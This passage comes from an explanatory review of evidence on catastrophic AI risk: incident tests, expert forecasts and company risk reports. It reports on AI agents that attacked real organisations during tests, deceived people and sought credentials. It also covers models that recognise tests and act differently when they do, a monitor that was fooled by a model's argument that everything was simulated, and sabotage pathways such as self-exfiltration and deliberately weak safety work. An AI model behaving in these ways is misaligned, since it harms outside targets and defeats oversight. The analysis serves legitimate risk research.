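Anthropic also built simulated tests based on the incidents. In one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes to its training explain at least part of the improvement. It could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but more alignment training reduced that kind of reasoning on a test not used in training.

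The even newer Opus 5.5 never attacked in Järviniemi and colleagues' recreation, but they suggest this may be because it suspected a test. It wrote more often that someone might be testing its alignment, and models that suspect this generally do not attack. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model does not suspect a test.

AISI and Anthropic are closer on this than XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) suggests by presenting it as a disagreement. AISI says only that awareness may be part of the explanation, and Anthropic is cautious about its own results. Training could also have made the models both more careful and better at recognising tests.

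A model can be more willing to attack if it thinks the target is fake, or less willing if it thinks someone is judging its conduct. Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would harm real targets. Opus 5.5's clean record may understate how often it would do so. To find out how much each effect contributes, researchers would need tests that the models cannot recognise, or records of real work. Newer models also do not always behave better, as AISI's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra showed.

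### Misuse by people

None of the organisations running these tests wanted to harm anyone. Much of the public evidence on deliberate misuse comes from threat intelligence reports, in which AI companies describe accounts they have shut down.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and then demanded ransoms. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The company estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, although some of the secrets the model reported finding were invented or already public. That month, Google reported on malicious programs, some still experimental, that query a language model while they run. OpenAI had said in October that it had disrupted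 more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scams and covert influence campaigns. It found that they mostly used AI to speed up old methods.

Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic AI espionage disclosure*, which summarises an analysis by the consultancy Thoughtworks, notes that people in cybersecurity were sceptical of Anthropic's claims about the Chinese group. A company that sells AI has some interest in making its product look powerful, but also in not looking like a supplier to spies, so it is hard to guess which way any bias would run.

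The reports show that misuse happens, but they are weak evidence that AI makes criminals more capable. Criminals were extorting hospitals long before they had chatbots, and nobody can observe what the criminals in these reports would have done without AI. Each company also sees only its own services, so its reports miss criminals who run downloaded models on their own computers. The models of 2025 were much less capable than those of late 2026, so the finding about old methods is a poor guide to what criminals can do now.

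A company may fail to monitor for misuse even on its own services. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors had access to models without the filters and produced around 133 million exchanges. The fault also switched off the recording of suspicious exchanges, so nobody could find them later without searching the original transcripts. The lack of known misuse among those contractors is therefore less reassuring than it would be if suspicious exchanges had been recorded.

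### How databases count incidents

Public databases collect reports of incidents from many sources, mainly the news. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, relies on people to submit reports and on editors to group those about the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a monitor that uses AI to sort news stories into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where harm could plausibly occur.

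The monitor's second category is broad. One entry, OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*, records the publication of a risk report that cited the summer's incidents among its reasons for concern. The monitor's AI labelled the event a hazard because an unreleased model described in the report could plausibly cause harm. A total that includes such entries combines near misses with documents about danger, and it can count the same underlying events more than once.

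Even careful counts based on the three organisations' disclosures from the summer of 2026 differ widely depending on the unit counted.

| Organisation | Incidents | Agent runs that attacked or took unsanctioned action | Pool they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | About 700 | Tens of thousands of agents |
| Anthropic | 4 | 7 | 481 million transcripts, many of them irrelevant |
| AISI | 1 | 10 | 122 runs of one exercise |

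Most of the incidents are Anthropic's, but nearly 98% of the agent runs involved are OpenAI's. These figures don't show whose models are safer, because the organisations gave their agents different tasks and searched their records in different ways. Anthropic's count rose from three to four because the company searched further, so a company that searches more thoroughly can appear worse than one that doesn't search.

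Trends over time are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. If the use of AI had tripled that year, incidents per use would have fallen by almost half (1.56 ÷ 3 = 0.52). Greater press interest could also raise the total without any change in how AI systems behave. Each entry also counts equally in the total, whether it records a fake celebrity video or a death.

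The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, and that METR has already documented dozens more across the major AI companies. If companies also recorded how many agents had the opportunity to misbehave, researchers could use the logs to estimate how often agents do so, which they cannot do from news reports. Even without those counts, a record of every incident would give testers examples to recreate.

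### Warning shots or security failures

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and OpenAI and Anthropic have both since mentioned the incidents in arguing for pacing. On this reading, the incidents are small versions of one way AI could cause a catastrophe. Agents with an ordinary goal sought credentials and greater access because these were useful, much as one would expect from Carlsmith's argument. They deceived people, and hundreds of them cooperated against a company that nobody had told them to attack. The same conduct by more capable agents against a more important target could do far more harm.

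Others see the incidents mainly as a security failure. Dubach argues that explanations based only on the model are weak, because an agent can do only what its tools and permissions allow. Plenty of evidence supports this view. The testers had switched off safeguards, some tasks were impossible, and Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been offline as intended. Anthropic also found that the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Most customers never use a model under the conditions that produced these attacks.

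Weak security explains how the agents could reach real targets, but not why they attacked them. In the AISI exercise, models with the same internet access behaved quite differently, and Mythos 5 sometimes attacked in simulation despite a written instruction not to. AISI (2026) therefore treats alignment as a separate contributing cause, but says a test environment should prevent harm however the model behaves. A model's alignment and the safeguards around it can also fail together. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

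The incidents are good evidence only for the early steps of a pathway. The harm was far below Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold and the lower ones in California's SB 53. The incidents also do not resemble a system hiding its own aim for months. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases, and METR traces the Hugging Face attack to cheating on a benchmark.

The attack also ended without anyone having to overcome determined resistance. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. People took longer to understand what was happening. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. The alert that led to the full investigation came on 19 July, six days after Hugging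 Face shut the agents out.

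## What experts and forecasters estimate

Tests and incidents are evidence about the early steps of a pathway. Researchers mostly have to ask people about the later steps and the chance that a whole pathway ends in catastrophe. In a survey, a large group answers the same questions, usually once. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own in further rounds. A forecasting tournament scores people's predictions as the results come in and rewards them for accuracy. A consensus panel reviews the evidence and agrees on a text, usually without giving probabilities of its own.

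### Twenty-four risks over five years

In autumn 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts, of whom 214 completed every round. For each risk within their expertise, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was by September 2030. They did this once assuming "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

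| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" requires someone to deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapon design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit both categories.

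These five risks rank highest by average severity rather than by chance of catastrophe, so the list leaves out misalignment, whose chance of catastrophe was about 17%, well above that of false information. With mitigations, that chance fell to 9%. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) were the other two risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations, and no risk fell below 5%.

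The biggest reductions were for risks with high initial estimates. Experts may have thought these risks were easier to reduce, or the higher figures may have had more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues cannot tell which. They also described the mitigations in only one sentence, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. The second column is therefore weak evidence that any particular safeguard would work.

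### What the 10% figures leave out

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI will either acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that "could kill millions". The study does not support a claim that specific, because its top severity level also includes $100 billion in damage with no deaths. Each expert gave a single set of points per risk, so nobody can work out how much of the 21% stands for deaths. The team originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

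The choice of experts probably pushed the estimates up too. Nearly all of them had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and people who expect little harm from AI are less likely to choose that career. Some nominated themselves. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 20% completed the survey. Only nine participants said they worked at a frontier AI company, and 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. Some risks had few specialists, with only 34 people claiming expertise in environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They chose specialists because generalists would struggle to distinguish 24 technical risks, which is a reasonable trade-off for a study about priorities.

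The experts did not estimate the overall chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, and it cannot be calculated from their 18 separate figures because the risks are clearly linked. For example, competition could lead a company to release a model with dangerous capabilities, which a criminal then uses for a cyberattack, so one disaster would count under three headings. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the overall chance would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). It would be only 21.5%, the highest single figure, if the other catastrophes happened only alongside the most likely one. The study does not establish where between these values the overall chance lies, or whether it is higher than both.

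Peter Slattery, one of the lead researchers, told MIT Sloan that the research isn't intended to predict the future with certainty. It is more useful for setting priorities, but only roughly, because the top three risks tied at 3.49 out of 5 for severity and the fifth scored 3.44. When all the experts chose three top concerns from the full list, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%.

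### Surveys of AI researchers

In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller (2025) describe a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They told the 100 most cited AI researchers that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", and 29 of them replied.

The best-known survey of this kind is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts. In late 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, about 15% of those they contacted. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it had, up from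 49% in the group's 2016 survey. The question did not cover how much more priority it should get, or what should get less.

The answers also depended on wording. The median was 5% for a question about AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 10% for a version that specified human inability to control AI as the cause. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered each version, but the groups were large and random, and most of the difference probably arose because the second version gave people a concrete story to imagine.

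A smaller survey suggests that many researchers answer without knowing the arguments. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, which underlies Carlsmith's argument. This is a reason to give such surveys less weight, but people who know the arguments may have studied them because they already found them convincing.

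### Specialists against forecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to test whether debate could bring opposing groups closer to agreement. It recruited 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. From June to October, participants made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive explanations.

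The groups still disagreed widely about AI. The median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that by 2100 AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The superforecasters' medians were about 2.1% and 0.38%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a second attempt, in 2023, in which 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics spent two months looking for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. At the end, the concerned group still gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by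 only about one percentage point. Much of their dispute was about how soon serious harm might come, since their estimates of the chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports scores for 38 of the 172 short-term questions in the 2022 tournament. Both superforecasters and specialists underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists 24.6%.

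This weakens the case for very low risk estimates that assumed slow progress. But across all subjects, the specialists were only about as accurate as the other group, and individual members of both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. People's accuracy also had no meaningful correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so the scores do not show whose estimates for 2100 to believe.

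The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* covers a later study in which the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and fell back to about 0.4% if safeguards were also in place. The experts did not expect AI to match the team before 2030, but a model had done so by April 2025.

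### A panel that answers every month

One-off surveys date quickly, so in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction after critics noticed that it had misreported the answers to one question. The question asked what share of the panel would later agree that a scenario had come true, but the institute had reported the answers as the probability of the scenario.

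Superforecasters have moved closer to experts on how important AI will be by 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 people repeated an earlier forecast on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. Both groups may still underestimate AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, and AI did so in November 2026 with the Riemann hypothesis.

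In May and June 2026, the panel answered questions about catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves up to 2030.

| AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

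In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Forecasters thought rapid progress was more dangerous because society would have less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a disaster on this scale could occur, which is also why Carlsmith gave his fifth premise only 40%. The 2100 figures are close to those of the superforecasters and the AI specialists in 2022, so different expectations about speed may explain part of the disagreement between those two groups.

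The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts put it at 62%, superforecasters at 70% and the public at 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Mistakes, which Shah and colleagues left out of their analysis, look much more important at this lower threshold.

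These experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it ever happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians (0.62 × 0.25) gives roughly a 16% chance of an event from any cause by then. The Delphi experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5% over nearly the same period, with the same financial threshold and a far higher threshold for deaths. The two results are consistent only if the Delphi experts were more worried or had in mind many harms that are not single events, such as a gradual loss of privacy or democracy. Both are likely. The 21.5% is therefore a poor estimate of the chance of a sudden disaster.

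### The international report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives no overall probability of catastrophe. More than 100 experts contributed to it. The writers, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, decided on the content, and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback. The report covers evidence published before December 2025, and some of its conclusions already need updating.

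| Risk | Conclusion in the report | What remained in dispute | Evidence since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | AI matches or beats experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, and developers could not rule out that it would help novices | How much materials, equipment and practical skill still hold people back | Hong and colleagues found no significant uplift for novices in a laboratory, using mid-2025 models |
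| Cyberattack | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI, mainly to speed up or expand existing methods | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more | GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its tests on AISI's mock company network |
| Loss of control | Systems show early signs of the relevant abilities, but not enough to cause it | Whether it is plausible at all | About 700 OpenAI agents attacked an outside company during a test |

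The experts disagreed most about loss of control. Some consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others believe AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to three questions: what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people, and what access people will give them. This breakdown is more helpful than an average of the experts' estimates because researchers can study each question separately.

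The reassuring part of the report's conclusion depended partly on agents being unable to work alone for long. Some of the agents in Anthropic's incidents later worked for 10 to 34 hours. One of the barriers described in the report is therefore much lower now, but that doesn't make loss of control imminent because, according to the report, it would take several advanced abilities together.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* explains why they began publishing shorter updates between editions of their annual report. The first update came out before the 2026 report. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a separate review from November 2026, describes strong evidence of AI-assisted cyberattacks and fraud, but it still lists capability tests and expert assessments as the main evidence for catastrophic risks.

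### Agreement without a track record

Weather forecasters can check thousands of past forecasts to see whether it rained on 10% of the days they gave a 10% chance of rain. Nobody can check forecasts of AI catastrophe this way. Averaging many people's answers cancels out some individual errors, and in the 2022 tournament the group median was considerably more accurate than a typical member. But averaging doesn't correct errors that everyone shares, and both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress.

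The studies that agree are also less independent of one another than they appear. At least six writers of the international report are also listed as authors on the Delphi study, and many of that study's authors took part in it as experts. The international report also uses forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. If all these people have read the same scenarios and test results, a flaw in that material could mislead them all in the same way.

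Years without a catastrophe will settle these disagreements only slowly. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next five years and another gives 1%. If no catastrophe happens in that time, the evidence favours the lower estimate by only 1.1 to 1 (0.99 ÷ 0.90). After ten such periods, or 50 years, it would favour the lower estimate by just 2.6 to 1. A catastrophe in the first five years would favour the higher estimate by 10 to 1.

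Expert agreement can still guide action, though it does not establish that the chance of catastrophe is 10% rather than 1%. It can show that concern is not confined to a few people, as the 2023 survey did, and identify risks that deserve study. When people who disagree about the odds of catastrophe agree that faster progress raises them, that is a reason to take the speed of progress seriously.

The Delphi estimates are high enough to be partly tested by September 2030. The probabilities average at least 10% across 18 risks, so the expected number reaching the catastrophic level by then under business as usual is about two, whether or not the risks are linked. If none does, the experts were probably too pessimistic, though that conclusion is weaker if the risks are linked, and new safeguards could also explain the result. The test would also require judging whether AI had caused, say, $100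 billion of harm through false information, and experts may disagree about that.

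## Risk models and company risk reports

A company deciding whether to release a model has to combine trial results, test scores, incidents and forecasts into one judgement of risk. It can quantify each step of a pathway to harm and calculate the overall risk, or it can write an argument claim by claim and judge in words how well each claim holds. Nuclear engineers rely heavily on calculation, while AI companies have mostly published written arguments.

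### From nuclear power to AI

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of each sequence of events that could end in an accident, then adds up those chances. It became prominent during the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core. Suppose a plant has a 5% chance each year of losing its connection to the grid. When that happens, the backup generators fail 1% of the time. If they fail, the batteries also fail 2% of the time, and in 10% of those cases the staff fail to restore power before the core overheats. The chance of the whole sequence is one in a million per year (0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.10). Engineers repeat this for every other sequence they can think of, which shows them where a new safeguard would reduce the total most.

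The figure for the generators is based on data, because operators start them regularly and record the failures. Failures that share a cause are harder to account for. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's connection to the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators and several reactors' batteries. Treating those failures as independent would have made the disaster look almost impossible.

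Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why the method does not transfer directly to AI. Engineers can divide a power network into transformers, breakers and other parts with known failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a modern AI model that way. An AI system may also develop new ways to fail, which the paper compares to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

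In their version, assessors first look for hazards by examining one aspect of the system at a time, such as its capabilities, knowledge or access. They trace pathways forwards from these aspects to possible harms, and backwards from the harms. They then place each harm's likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as ones spanning a factor of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

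Broad bands are appropriate because the evidence is poor, but the uncertainty grows quickly with each step in a pathway. If an assessor can only place each of four probabilities within a tenfold range, the highest possible product is 10,000 times the lowest. The systematic search for hazards may therefore be more useful than the totals on the report card.

### How errors multiply

Smaller errors matter too. Take a pathway with four steps, where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

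| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If every true figure is half the estimate | 10% | 5% | 15% | 2.5% | 0.0019% |
| The assessor's estimate | 20% | 10% | 30% | 5% | 0.03% |
| If every true figure is double the estimate | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% | 0.48% |

If each of the four steps is off by a factor of two in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 16 (2⁴). The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 256, from about one in 53,000 to one in 200.

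Independent errors partly cancel. If each of the four estimates is equally likely to be double or half the true value, their product will be wrong by a factor of 16 only one time in eight, and exactly right three times in eight. But one assessor usually makes all four estimates based on the same view of how capable the model is, so the errors will tend to go in the same direction. For a similar reason, Carlsmith's estimate rose from 5% to about 40% when he used his high-end figure for every premise.

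### Calculating the risk from cyberattacks

Cyberattacks suit this kind of calculation better than most AI risks because they happen constantly and police, insurers and security companies keep records of them. In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI published nine models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model covers one kind of attack and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage each successful attack does.

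A hypothetical example shows why it helps to separate these quantities. If 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success causes $1 million in damage, the expected damage is $50 million a year. Suppose AI increases the number of groups by 20%, the attempts per group to 15, the success rate to 7.5% and the damage per success by 10%. The expected damage nearly triples to $148.5 million a year, although no single quantity rises by more than half. A trial that measured only the success rate would miss most of the increase.

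SaferAI got its estimates from a Delphi study with human experts and from language models playing the part of experts. The humans and the models both judged what a given score on two hacking benchmarks would mean for each quantity. The team then ran many simulations with values drawn from these estimates, so each result came with a range.

The least certain part of the risk models is the link between a benchmark score and success against a real target. Once AI models solve nearly all of a benchmark, the score no longer separates strong models from stronger ones, and the experts have to extrapolate. The simulated experts are a weaker source than the human ones because language models learn from much the same text and may share the same mistakes. Adding more simulated experts could narrow the range of estimates without making it more accurate. The risk models are still useful for comparing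 defences, since an error that affects every option equally will not change which option is best.

### What Anthropic's risk reports cover

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the models the company had deployed by summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low.

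The first full report, in February 2026, covered four threat models. Anthropic considered all its AI models, including any that only its own staff used, and assessed both the models' abilities and its own safeguards.

| Threat model | What Anthropic feared | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | An AI model misuses its access inside an organisation and makes a future catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
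| Automated research | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power, or helps AI systems with dangerous goals | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups get such weapons with AI help | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced groups make something far worse than past disasters | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

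For each threat model, Anthropic assessed the marginal risk relative to other developers' systems and the absolute risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. Absolute risk is an important check, since a company could do well on marginal risk merely because its rivals were just as dangerous.

The reports also define catastrophe very narrowly. Anthropic now uses the term for existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", whereas its 2023 policy mentioned thousands of deaths. The company deals with legal definitions, such as the one in California's SB 53, in separate documents. A "very low" risk rating in 2026 is therefore compatible with a much larger chance of the harms SB 53 covers.

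In August, Anthropic grouped the same subjects under misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Cyberattacks are not a main threat model in either report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds this odd but understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough. The omission is harder to defend now that models can break into a well-designed test network.

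The February rating for known weapons relied partly on filters that were not running for Anthropic's contractors until April. The Next Web considers this the most serious matter in the August report, ahead of the new misalignment rating that most press coverage led with. The reasoning in February may have been sound, but one of the facts behind it was wrong, and a careful reader outside the company could not have found the error.

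### Eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe

Both reports use the same list of pathways for misalignment:

1. doing deliberately weak work across much of the company's safety research;
2. undermining particular safety projects;
3. leaving hidden openings in code for later misaligned models;
4. corrupting the data that will train later models;
5. copying itself out of the company and operating independently;
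6. running inside the company for a long time without permission;
7. undermining research at other major AI developers;
8. undermining decisions in major governments.

Most of these forms of sabotage would make a later catastrophe more likely rather than kill people directly. They would often do so by weakening the work meant to prevent it. In February, Anthropic gave priority to those that would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by at least half, for example from 4% to 6%.

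For the August report, Anthropic defined misalignment in terms of a model's internal computations. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic considers a computation misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for Claude. The computation doesn't have to be visible from outside the model. Anthropic then divided the expected harm into parts that it could argue about separately.

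| Source of expected harm | Meaning | Anthropic's judgement in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | The company has reason to think it exists | Expected harm is low and likely to be mitigated |
| Unknown pervasive misalignment | Severe, and present across a wide range of situations | Very unlikely, and somewhat likely to be mitigated if it exists |
| Unknown context-dependent misalignment | Severe, but present only in narrow conditions that testing could miss | Expected harm is low and likely to be mitigated |
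| Deliberately engineered misalignment | Someone put it there on purpose | Risk is low |
| Anything outside the eight pathways | – | The list of threats is sufficient |

For each of the first three rows, the expected harm is the probability that the misalignment occurs, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, which is true by definition but helps only if someone can measure the factors. Anthropic mostly gives its estimates of them in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". Separating the factors still has some value, because critics can say which one they reject.

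### Why the rating rose to "low"

Anthropic's separate claims imply that the risk from natural misalignment along the eight pathways is very low, but Mowshowitz says the company rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain. He adds that the total could not have been "very low" anyway, because it includes the risk from engineered misalignment, which Anthropic rated as low.

Anthropic's confidence had been falling for months. In an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, it put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. The August report also covered Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that the company uses internally and has no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident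 in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer detect improvements in ability. SaferAI's method would have the same problem.

So the new rating reflects weaker evidence of safety more than any measured increase in danger. Nobody outside the company can tell how big the change was, because a move from "very low" to "low" could mean a doubling or a hundredfold rise.

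### Would anyone have noticed?

Much of the case depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks on them. If that is true, the company can treat seeing no signs of serious misalignment as good evidence that there is none. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

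The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the company was to notice a problem. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has serious hidden misalignment, and then the company finds no sign of it.

| Chance that the company would have noticed | Chance of hidden misalignment after it finds none |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

A clean record cuts the risk to about a ninth of its starting value if the chance of noticing a problem was 90%, but hardly changes it if the chance was 10%. These figures are invented, but any argument from a clean record depends on the chance of noticing in the same way. Three of the four limitations that Anthropic lists for its misalignment assessment are things it may have missed: stronger covert capabilities, a model that recognizes tests more often, and narrow forms of misalignment that are harder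 to find than Anthropic expects.

Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice misalignment that appeared across many situations. He points to the incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests, which Anthropic discovered only when it searched old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. The comparison is not entirely fair, because widespread misalignment would leave far more evidence than a few cases in 141,000 transcripts. The incidents are stronger evidence against the claim about context-dependent misalignment, which would be just as rare. Anthropic is less confident of that claim, and Mowshowitz considers the arguments for it pretty weak. He also objects that narrow conditions can be the ones that matter most, such as when a model is sure that nobody is testing it or has a great deal to gain.

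The evidence on known misalignment also changed soon after publication. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published less than four weeks after the report came out on 14 August, Anthropic stopped treating the break-ins as mainly operational failures. The change shows that the company had misjudged one of the few examples of serious misbehaviour it knew about, though not that catastrophic harm was likely in July.

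### Is the list complete?

A nuclear engineer who leaves a sequence of failures out of a risk estimate has in effect given it a probability of zero. Leaving a pathway off a list of ways AI could cause catastrophe has the same effect. If each of the eight pathways contributed a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and they did not overlap, the total would be 0.8%. Adding one missing pathway with a 1% chance would more than double that total.

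Anthropic devotes about two pages of a 186-page report to arguing that the list is sufficient, and about nine to covert capabilities. Length is a crude measure, but the argument is also thin. Mowshowitz says that in it Anthropic tends to pick the clearest form of a danger, show that this form is unlikely, and infer that the whole danger is unlikely. He considers the list useful but doesn't accept that ruling out eight pathways rules out all the others. A company's success in dealing with eight threats it has prepared for is weak evidence of how it would handle one it has not thought of.

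Anthropic counts harm that is a side effect of a misaligned action, but deliberately excludes "honest mistakes" and intentional misuse. Its February account of sabotage had included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The newer definition would exclude a case where an AI agent burned out a power line because it lacked a maintenance record, even if many people died.

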